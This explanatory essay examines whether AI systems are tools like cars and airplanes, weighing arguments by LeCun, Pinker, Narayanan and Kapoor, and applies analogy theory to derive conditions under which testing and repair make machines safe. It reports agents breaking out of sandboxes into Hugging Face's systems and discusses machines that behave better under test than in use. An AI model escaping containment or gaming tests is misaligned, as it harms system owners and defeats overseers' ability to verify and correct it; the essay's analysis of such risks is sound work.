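# Are AI systems tools like cars and airplanes?

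## What does it mean to call an AI system a tool?

The tool view of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that an AI system is a device of the same general kind as a hammer, a car or an airplane. On this view, people build AI systems for their own purposes and so can understand and control them. "AI system" here means software such as OpenAI's chat program ChatGPT, which has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to write text, recognise images or operate other software. Opponents of the tool view hold that some AI systems pursue goals and make decisions in ways no earlier machine did, so experience with earlier machines is a poor guide to them.

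People often compare AI to a tool in everyday speech. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. "Tool" was the largest group, with 10% of the answers, and "brain" was about as large. One respondent compared AI to a car engine, where you get more out the more you put in. Another compared it to a dog that can be gentle but may suddenly bite. Over those months, comparisons to a teacher or a friend became more frequent, and comparisons to a computer became less frequent.

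Scholars also disagree about whether AI is a tool. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" and argues that it is a tool and not an agent. Part of her position is a recommendation that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. The everyday argument depends on the stronger claim that people *can* keep it there.

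### Two versions of the argument

Dominik Schlienger gives the tool view in a blunt form in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*: the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. Written out in premises, the argument that usually goes with such comparisons runs like this:

1. People make AI systems.
2. People understand and control the things they make, as cars and airplanes show.
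3. So people can understand and control AI systems.

This is the argument from making. Hardly anyone disputes that people make AI systems, so the argument depends on premise 2. If that premise covers everything people make, the conclusion follows with certainty, but a single product that its makers fail to understand or control would refute the premise. If it covers only most things people make, the conclusion is only probable, and it holds only to the extent that AI systems are typical products. Cars and airplanes can't settle which reading is correct, since they are just two examples that the person making the argument picked because they turned out well.

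More often people argue something weaker:

1. Cars, airplanes and other complex machines were dangerous at first.
2. People made them much safer by testing them, finding out what went wrong and repairing it.
3. AI systems resemble those machines in whatever it was that let testing and repair work.
4. So testing and repair will make AI systems safe too.

This argument from repair is much easier to defend because it does not require anyone to understand a machine fully before using it. It depends mainly on premise 3, which people who use the argument tend to leave unstated. The conclusion also covers only the eventual outcome, leaving open how much damage happens on the way and whether all of it can be undone.

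In *Taming AI*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) gives a careful version of the comparison. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners kept using fire but changed their building materials and regulations. When cars arrived, societies built roads, wrote traffic rules and required drivers to earn a licence. The tech blogger Kevin Andrews told the Canadian radio station VOCM that anyone who keeps building faster race cars has to spend as much time on the brakes as on the engine. Both men treat safety as something people have to work for.

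Jones also limits his comparison with cars. A program that reads medical scans has a narrow task and a measurable result, so people can test, verify and certify it. A general-purpose system has no single correct answer to measure it against, and Jones concludes that verification alone is not enough to control it. He says people must also contain it by filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its behaviour and keeping humans involved in decisions. Jones therefore does not accept premise 3 for all AI systems.

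### Artefacts, tools and agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry breaks the standard definition of an artefact into three conditions: someone produces it intentionally, does so by modifying some material, and has a purpose for the result. A hammer meets all three, but wood shavings on a carver's floor do not, because the carver was not trying to make them. Some philosophers extend the definition to software, and under that definition AI systems are artefacts. This does not settle whether they are tools like hammers, because the category has unclear boundaries. The anthropologist Dan Sperber counts domesticated animals as biological artefacts, and the owner of a guard dog does not usually expect it to be as predictable as a hammer.

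A tool is an artefact that serves its user's purposes and pursues none of its own. In *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, Crul (2023) argues that people who use the word take for granted that a tool is passive, has no desires, stays where its user left it, works the same way from one year to the next, and can be thrown away or switched off. Crul traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that a natural thing has the source of its changes in itself, while a made thing gets its purpose from its maker. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) starts from the same philosophy but concludes that advanced AI systems are composite artefacts, made of parts that are complete artefacts themselves, and that they cannot be treated as simple objects with one imposed purpose.

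An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. This definition is useful because it falls between the very loose and very strict senses of the word.

The loose sense of "agent" comes from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, the parts that carry out actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats this definition. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries as agents. If an airplane is an agent, it makes no sense to say that AI is an agent and not a tool like an airplane.

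Philosophers usually define agency more strictly. On the standard conception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and the usual theory explains intentional action by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether software can have such states depends on what having them requires. Some philosophers think it is correct to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps predict behaviour, while others require that the right internal states really exist. One account of "minimal agency" counts bacteria as agents, because they maintain themselves, but excludes artificial systems.

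When Margaryan denies that AI is an agent, she uses a strict sense of the word that requires forethought, intentionality and the capacity to reflect on oneself. She may be right. But a program that lacks all of these could still delete the wrong files in the ninth step of a task, and the question of control is about what the program does at such steps. The middling definition therefore takes no position on whether a system has an inner life. Product names don't help identify agents, since according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), people in the field apply "agent" to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

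### Weights, training and objectives

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted automatically on data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes the most common design, the neural network, as layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. Training is the automatic process that adjusts the weights to improve a score, called the objective. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The computer checks which word came next, shifts each weight slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions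 of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

The objective may differ from what the developers want. They may want true answers, while the score measures how much raters like an answer, and a false answer that sounds right can please a rater. As Jones puts it, the system learns a statistical approximation of what people appear to prefer. The developers choose the data, the objective and the training program, but they do not write the individual rules that the finished network follows. This is the short reply to the claim that a computer only does what people tell it to do. *Isn't AI just a tool like any other?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, grants that a program always does what its programmers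 programmed, but points out that a trained network may still not do what they wanted.

### Where the categories overlap

Five examples show how the definitions fit together. The autopilot is a conventional one that keeps an airplane at a set altitude and on a set course by following rules engineers wrote. A coding agent is a language model that developers have connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and react to the results.

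| Example | Artefact? | Tool? | Agent? | Machine-learning system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely: it repeats one choice, heater on or off | Usually not |
| Autopilot | Yes | Yes | To a degree: it steers along a route that the pilot entered | No |
| Language model answering one question | Yes | In most uses | Barely: it produces text and stops | Yes |
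| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

A tool can pursue a goal, as a thermostat does. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter from the 2023 edition of the textbook that lists thermostats as agents, notes that a thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that it has them. These preferences are its designer's. The same chapter adds that an agent can sometimes acquire goals while it is running. Anything that can do this is not a tool in the sense defined above.

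People use both "agent" and "tool" for the same coding program. Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an agent that can plan, execute and iterate on software projects, and a few lines later says "I am using it as a tool". Using it as a tool here means asking the program for a plan first, questioning its decisions, requesting sources for the alternatives, and only then letting it build. Someone else could give the same program the same task and let it work unsupervised. "Tool" in this sense partly describes the user's habits, so it can stop applying when those habits change, even if the software stays the same. Coding agents also use tools of their own, such as a web browser or a memory file, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that one agent can call on another, so a program can use other programs while being used itself.

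A system can be both a tool and an agent, as long as every goal it pursues comes from the person using it. Whether a given AI system meets this condition depends on how it behaves, so we can't settle the question by definition.

### Three parts of control

"Control" covers three abilities: setting what a system does, foreseeing what it will do, and correcting or stopping it. A driver in a working car has all three, which is probably why the car is such a persuasive example and why it is easy to miss that someone can have one of these abilities without the others.

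Setting what something does, foreseeing what will happen and being able to stop it are separate abilities. A driver who ties the steering wheel in place, wedges the accelerator down and jumps out has set what the car does, but on a road she does not know, she cannot foresee where it will end up, and she can no longer stop it. A weather forecaster can foresee tomorrow's storm but cannot set its course or stop it. The handler of a guard dog on a strong leash can pull it back at any moment without knowing which visitor it will go for or having chosen its temper. Training gives the handler some power to set the dog's behaviour, but Jones observes that even a well-trained dog may chase a squirrel, and at that moment only a physical constraint helps.

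AI researchers sometimes use the word "control" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "control" only for monitoring and intervening once a system is in use, and covers system design under a separate heading. A researcher who says a system is under control may therefore mean only that someone is watching it and can intervene.

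Supporters of the tool view also tend to consider one ability at a time. Schlienger's point that computers run on algorithms concerns setting behaviour, while Andrews's brakes and the off switch in Crul's list concern stopping. Each point may be correct without showing that people have the other two abilities. The argument from making requires all three, because its conclusion is that people both understand and control AI systems. The argument from repair requires less foresight at the start, but it still requires that people notice a fault when it appears, can correct it, and have reason to expect that the corrected system will behave as intended.

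## Why do many experts say AI is a tool like any other?

Some people who know machine learning well defend the tool view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two outlooks, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents who had never heard of terms from safety research, such as "scalable oversight", leaned towards the tool outlook and worried less about catastrophe. The paper suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The tool outlook could also explain the unfamiliarity, since a person who is sure that AI is an ordinary tool has little reason to read papers about losing control of it. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

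The best-known experts who call AI a tool have argued with worried colleagues for years, so they are familiar with the opposing arguments. They may mean that engineers can make AI safe, that society will absorb it slowly, that it has no purposes of its own, or that people must be held responsible for what it does. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Engineers can make AI safe, as they made jets safe

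Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta and founder of AMI Labs, has compared AI with vehicles for at least ten years. He won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but he does not share their deep worry about where that work leads. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only after a series of stupid engineering mistakes. He compared them to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

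In June 2023, Yann LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Voonze's *Godfather of AI says warnings that it's a threat to humanity are "ridiculous"* repeats the remark. He also told the BBC that if a design turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, gives his reasoning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he argued, but making one reliable takes thermodynamics, mechanical engineering and decades of fine-tuning, which engineers can apply only to an actual design. In his view, nobody has a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet, so that work can't start. He also argued that nobody would switch on a finished system untested, just as nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on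 the first transatlantic jet without a test flight.

This version of the argument from repair adds that most safety work has to wait until a particular machine exists, because the work consists of finding and fixing that machine's faults. LeCun expects AI to become safe through repeated refinement, like every new technology before it, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him naming cars and airplanes as examples.

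The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls AI "like any other technology", which people develop incrementally, test before they use it and then keep adjusting. As evidence, he notes that Western societies in the early 20th century tolerated shocking rates of accidental death at work, at home and in transport. As they came to value life more, governments and engineers studied accident statistics and introduced regulations, safety devices and design changes. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks. Pinker complains that people who fear AI ignore this history.

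The figure is good evidence that people can make dangerous machines much safer, but the method behind it depends on statistics from accidents that have already happened. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's jet comparison, pointing out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. Societies could survive those losses and keep flying. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates about AI risk that includes LeCun's as an example, identifies this as a central point of disagreement. Opponents argue that existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, allow no second chance. The open question is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to harm from which nobody recovers.

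LeCun replies that the early failures will be small. He told the BBC that progress might bring an AI as powerful as a rat's brain, but it would still run in a data centre with an off switch. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in an iNews24 report whose Korean title begins *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with superhuman powers. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. If he's right, engineers will find most faults while they can still fix them, provided that the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones and companies stop when they find something wrong.

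LeCun's comments on recent accidents make it harder to count on AI companies to repair faults. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed what he called leaky and horribly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain the agents, and said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security. He called such incidents "totally preventable". Perhaps they are, but OpenAI did not prevent this one, and the argument that faults can be repaired depends on the companies being competent to repair them. Pinker's assurance that people test machines before they use them also depends on the test itself doing no harm.

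The comparison with 1930 also depends on a forecast, because it justifies waiting only while nobody is close to having the machine. In June 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reported LeCun's prediction that large language models were a passing fad. That prediction has not come true. By October 2026, LeCun was saying that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, but that robots still struggled with chores many ten-year-olds can do without training. The Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (2026) reported his remarks in an article whose title translates as *Turing Award winner Yann LeCun: AI's next breakthrough will come from world models*. World models, which AMI Labs is building, are systems that predict how the physical world will change after a given action.

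LeCun's narrower forecast, that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, remains open. He repeated it to students in Paris in September 2026, and Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) observes that he therefore disagrees with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about the technology as well as the risk. But even if the models are too weak to be dangerous, people may not be able to control them. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun agreed with many safety researchers that models which write one word after another are uncontrollable, but thought them too weak to be a threat. In Seoul he was more confident about control, and said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He also said there that such models do not reliably predict the consequences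 of actions, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. That limitation is a reason to doubt that they will take over the world, but also a reason not to let them run a company's computers unsupervised.

Part of Pinker's chapter is now out of date. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems could handle only problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, enormous training sets, an unchanging environment and no need for stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning. He likened each system to an idiot savant that could hardly do anything its makers had not built it for. Some language models can now prove theorems, which takes many steps of abstract reasoning, and the same models can draft letters and repair programs, so his description no longer fits. The description was one of his reasons not to expect a sudden takeover, but his points about accident statistics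 and motives do not depend on it.

### Society will absorb AI slowly

In May 2026, while discussing jobs, LeCun called AI "just another set of tools" and said it did not differ in kind from earlier technological revolutions (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already developed the same idea into a full account of AI and society in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

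"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. It means that AI is not something like a separate species. The paper describes today's AI as normal, predicts that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommends treating it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The paper is about the relationship between a technology and a whole society, and a note sets aside whether an individual user does better to think of a program as a tool or as an intern.

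Experts who call AI a tool like any other expect it to transform the economy over decades. Someone first has to invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to adopt those products and spread them through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A laboratory could double a model's test scores in a year while a hospital goes on working much as before, which gives institutions time to notice problems and adapt.

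AI is sometimes adopted quickly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun recalls that basically every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing the benefit. Automatic emergency braking in cars, which used neural networks to recognise images, took a few years. This difference fits Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, which treats highly consequential tasks separately from less consequential ones. A phone maker can replace a speech recogniser in a software update, and a mistake leads to a misspelled message, but changing a car's brakes calls for more caution.

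Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, access or authority. Pinker similarly writes that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Because of this distinction, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in charge even of AI far more advanced than today's. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. This work would include giving AI tasks, checking the results and deciding what it may access. They think that keeping control requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policies.

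Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger than LeCun's in one respect, because it would not fail if language models kept improving. Its weak point is the distinction between capability and power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used their skill at hacking to gain access that nobody had meant to give them, so greater hacking capability brings more power. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this calls for better security, which would fit their general advice to make society more resilient to failures. They reject drastic interventions aimed at superintelligence, because they expect these to make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

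Slow adoption offers less protection against what happens inside AI companies, because a company that uses one model to build the next does not have to wait for other industries to adopt it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that people may lose control if nothing constrains the process. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such "fast takeoff" scenarios and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They also concede that they cannot be certain, have put no probabilities on their predictions, and are describing what they see as the median outcome. A median forecast can be right and still offer little reassurance to someone worried about the worst few per cent of outcomes.

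### AI has no purposes of its own

In a December 2017 blog post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a tool's purpose comes from the person who uses it. He wrote that people first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning and will return with a great deal of both, so these are "just technologies" and other technologies can do the same job. He compared inventors with Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth, and said that Prometheus's goal matters, not the tools he uses to reach it. Brooks argued that someone could build swarms of killer drones without anything researchers would call AI, so people who dislike what such weapons do should work to ban those actions, whatever technology the weapons use. He also challenged people who wanted to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently.

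Some of this is out of date. Brooks was judging the AI of 2017, which he called narrow and not particularly powerful. AI can now write a working program from a request in plain English, which no other technology can do. His challenge has also had answers. Common Dreams reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, demands a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Even if these are bad rules, they make clear who would have to stop doing what.

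Pinker argues that becoming smarter would not give a machine ambitions of its own. He defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to attain a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both the ability to reason and a drive to dominate rivals, he says, because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. LeCun makes the same point in TIME with orangutans, which he describes as smart but not social, with no desire to dominate anybody.

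That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself breeds a will to power, but it does not show that AI systems lack goals. Pinker's own definitions make it hard to claim that they lack them. He explains purpose as the control of operations according to the difference between a current state and a goal state. A thermostat fits this description, and a coding agent working through a list of failing tests fits it better. The agent chooses its own steps toward the user's goal. If intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, a more intelligent agent will more often choose steps that its user did not foresee.

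Pinker considers a version of this worry in which people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town to do so. He argues that the story refutes itself because it requires people gifted enough to build an all-powerful system but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also requires a system smart enough to outwit everyone but unable to understand what they meant, even though interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. Language models partly support his view, since they usually interpret instructions as intended rather than literally. But his argument is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. By that distinction, a system could understand its user's intention and still do whatever its training had rewarded.

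Supporters of the tool view also mean different things by "tool". Margaryan contrasts AI as a tool with AI as a competitor and AI as a collaborator. She rejects the collaborator view because she thinks machines lack the agency a partner needs, and she cites critics who say collaborators must have a similar status and be capable of moral responsibility. LeCun also thinks AI will remain a tool for a long time. Yet he told Manyika that scientists will deal with AI much as a professor deals with a PhD student, and that AI will act as a staff of diligent research assistants who may solve individual problems better than the scientists do. "We will still be their boss", he said. A boss decides what her staff work on, but she leaves many of the steps to them and often can't foresee the result. LeCun's tool sounds rather like the collaborator Margaryan rejects, though one of lower rank.

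### People must answer for what AI does

Margaryan also objects to talk of AI agents because of its effect on people. She argues that describing AI as a rival takes agency away from individuals and transfers it to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control the machines. For example, if a bank says its AI "decided" to refuse a loan, the word "decided" hides the people who bought the system and chose its data and cut-off score. Calling the system a tool makes their role clear.

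US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an October 2026 opinion column in Perfil, he said it was the responsibility of OpenAI's management and not of "a group of agents". The columnist notes that LeCun and Bessent share a diagnosis but draw opposite conclusions from it. LeCun concludes that there is nothing to be afraid of, and Bessent that the companies must answer for what they do.

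We can hold a person responsible for what something else did without denying that it acted. A dog's owner can be to blame when it bites someone, but that doesn't make the dog a tool. Calling an AI system a tool can also direct attention to the wrong person. When someone hurts a neighbour with a hammer, we blame the person who swung it and hardly ever the manufacturer. But the company that trained an AI system made many of the choices that matter, and it might like to blame a customer for misusing a tool.

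Regulators have mostly treated AI as a tool. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the law professor Lee Jae-min (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because humans keep final decisions and responsibility, which makes accountability fairly straightforward. But it works only as long as AI systems stay within the boundaries people set, and Lee thinks recent incidents show that those boundaries are becoming hard to enforce. Lee also sees a contradiction in developers wanting systems that act more and more independently yet never make decisions. If such systems can't be built, a company may deserve blame for its decision to build or release a system that caused harm, even if nobody there could have stopped the harm once it began. Blaming the company would not restore anyone's ability to stop the next harm.

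## When does an analogy support a conclusion?

LeCun and Pinker both argue from analogy, LeCun with the turbojet and Pinker with accident statistics. Someone who argues this way starts with two things that are alike in some known respects, observes that one has a further feature, and concludes that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* calls the familiar thing the source and the less familiar one the target. In the argument from repair, cars and airplanes are the source and AI systems are the target. The further feature is that people made cars and airplanes safe by testing and repairing them. An argument from analogy never guarantees its conclusion, but some are much better than others.

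The argument from making is what Aristotle called an argument from example. In his illustration, the Thebans' war against the neighbouring Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, so it would be an evil for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes. The middle step is a general rule, and anyone who accepts it can reach the conclusion without hearing about the Phocians. Likewise, someone who believes that people control whatever they make doesn't need the example of cars to conclude that people control AI. The argument from repair includes no such rule, so its conclusion depends entirely on how good the comparison is.

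Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. The philosopher John Stuart Mill weighed known similarities against known differences. He thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say what counts as one property, so the ratio depends on how someone draws up the list, and that person usually favors one side. A supporter of the tool view can point out that companies design both cars and AI systems, advertise them and release new versions every year. A critic can reply that AI systems have no wheels and write poetry. Adding to either list in this way wouldn't help determine whether repair will work.

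### Likeness and causes

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, offered a better method in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Her simplest example concerns whether there might be people on the moon. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her comparison, which appears here with the name of each row added:

| Earth | Moon | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | Positive analogy |
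| Atmosphere | No atmosphere | Negative analogy |
| Humans | ? | Neutral analogy |

The positive analogy consists of the features that the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion of an argument from analogy always starts in the neutral analogy, because the argument is needed only if we don't already know whether the conclusion is true.

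Hesse calls the likenesses and differences across a row "horizontal" relations, and the connections down a column, which are usually causal, "vertical" relations. On Earth, the atmosphere does much more to keep people alive than the planet's round shape does. The argument therefore fails because the moon has no air, however many other features it shares with Earth. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes Hesse's advice that the argument is strong if we have reason to think that the shared features help cause the further one, and weak if the differences tend to prevent it. By this standard, the fact that people make both airplanes and AI systems supports the argument from repair only if being made by people helps explain why repair worked on airplanes.

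Hesse set three requirements for a good argument from analogy. The source (the thing we reason from) and the target (the thing we draw a conclusion about) must share observable features, the source's features must be causally connected, and the target must not be known to lack an essential feature of the source. Later philosophers found this too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but his prediction was reasonable, and he asked for an experiment to check it.

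The word "essential" is also a problem because what is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A car's wheels are essential to how it will handle ice, but they hardly matter to whether crash investigators can learn from its accidents. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things compared look alike. So pointing out that a language model looks nothing like a jet does not answer LeCun.

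### What has to carry over

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the connections inside the source. In his view, which he sets out at book length in Bartha (2009), *By Parallel Reasoning*, a good argument from analogy has to meet two requirements:

- **Prior association:** in the source, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature.
- **Potential for generalization:** there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference blocks it.

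Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might infer by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To test this analogy, Bartha would list every fact used in the proof about rectangles and check whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. He would not count the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes. A difference is critical if it removes something the proof relies on. For cars and airplanes, the explanation of why testing and repair worked takes the place of the proof.

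Some differences between the things compared make an argument by analogy stronger. Scientists have compared Mars with frozen Antarctic lakes, where microbes live despite the cold. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now. This made it less like Antarctica but strengthens the case for life on ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder. Such differences may also help the tool view. Developers can copy a program exactly, run it through thousands of tests overnight and replace it everywhere at once, whereas an airline has to bring each airplane into a hangar to modify it.

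Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen before only with morphine. He guessed that it might also dull pain as morphine does. He was right, but it took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans to show it. Similarly, the comparison with cars is reason enough to investigate whether testing and repair can make AI systems safe. A company that releases a powerful system because it expects to repair any faults later is relying on the much stronger conclusion that such repairs will work.

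### Why repair worked on cars and airplanes

A single repair illustrates most of the explanation. Suppose pilots report that the nose wheel of a new airliner sometimes comes down without locking. Engineers compare the reports with a written requirement that the wheel lock within a set time at any permitted temperature. They trace the fault to a valve where oil thickens in the cold. They fit a different valve, chill the whole assembly in a test chamber and lower the wheel several thousand times. Airlines install the new valve, and the fault does not return.

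That repair could have failed at several points. Working through them gives five conditions, which are a reconstruction and not an established standard:

1. People can write down the required behaviour precisely enough to check it.
2. Engineers understand the parts well enough to predict how the whole will behave.
3. Tests resemble use.
4. People notice failures, and the damage is limited enough for the makers to learn from them.
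5. The machine does not itself work against testing or correction.

A wheel is either locked or not, so pilots, engineers and regulators can agree on what counts as a fault and on when it is gone. Engineers can write this down as a specification, but a specification can't cover everything people want from a vehicle. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a car pleasant to drive, so carmakers rely partly on the opinions of test drivers. Safety was easier to specify because engineers could measure much of what people feared, such as fire, broken wings and brakes that don't stop the car in time.

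The engineers did not have to understand everything about the airliner either. They had to know enough about valves to find the faulty one, and enough about the rest of the airplane to be confident that replacing it would not interfere with the engines. Without that knowledge, they could still have tried changes and tested the results, but any change might have caused a new fault elsewhere.

Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might matter, and one purpose of the tests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Supporters of the tool view can fairly cite this practice, because good tests can make up for some ignorance about a system's parts, although the conclusion then depends more on the tests.

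A test provides evidence only about conditions like its own. If the chamber goes down to minus 40 degrees and an airline starts flying to a place where it is minus 50, the thousands of successful trials give much less reason for confidence. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used.

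The airliner's fault was also easy to notice. The harm from asbestos was harder to notice because the diseases it causes can take decades to appear, and builders kept installing it in the meantime. People also have to be able to recover from a failure. After a crash that kills everyone on board, investigators, the manufacturer and the rest of the fleet can remain, so the next airplane can be safer, but none of them would remain after an existential catastrophe.

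The valve behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test chamber, but some cars haven't. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Company staff did this deliberately, and outside researchers helped expose it by measuring emissions on the road. But this can happen without anyone intending it. If the process that produces a machine rewards passing tests more than working properly, the machine may do well only in tests, whether or not it wants anything.

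A machine that works against testing also undermines the other conditions. If it behaves better under test than in use, the tests no longer resemble use, and people miss failures they would otherwise have caught. Such behavior is harder to compensate for than gaps in engineers' understanding, which more testing can partly fill.

Supporters of the tool view might object that this argument credits the machines' design for safety that societies achieved. Pinker gives much of the credit to changing values, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to come mostly from institutions. The objection has considerable merit, since carmakers often knew how to make a car safer before any law required it. But a regulator who demands fewer crashes still relies on engineers who can find out why cars crash. If they can't, she can restrict where and how people use the machine, as Jones recommends for general-purpose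 AI. That might keep people safe, but it would do so by containing the machine, so the history of successful repairs would no longer be the reason to expect safety.

Meeting all five conditions would not prove that an AI system will become safe, either. That would require what some philosophers call a determination rule, which says that certain factors fully determine an outcome. For example, if a used car's price depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all six must sell for the same price to the same buyer. Nobody has shown that the five conditions fully determine whether repair succeeds, but they can be used to identify which differences between AI and airplanes matter. Whether an AI system meets them depends on how developers build and test it and on how it behaves.

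### Comparisons in place of models

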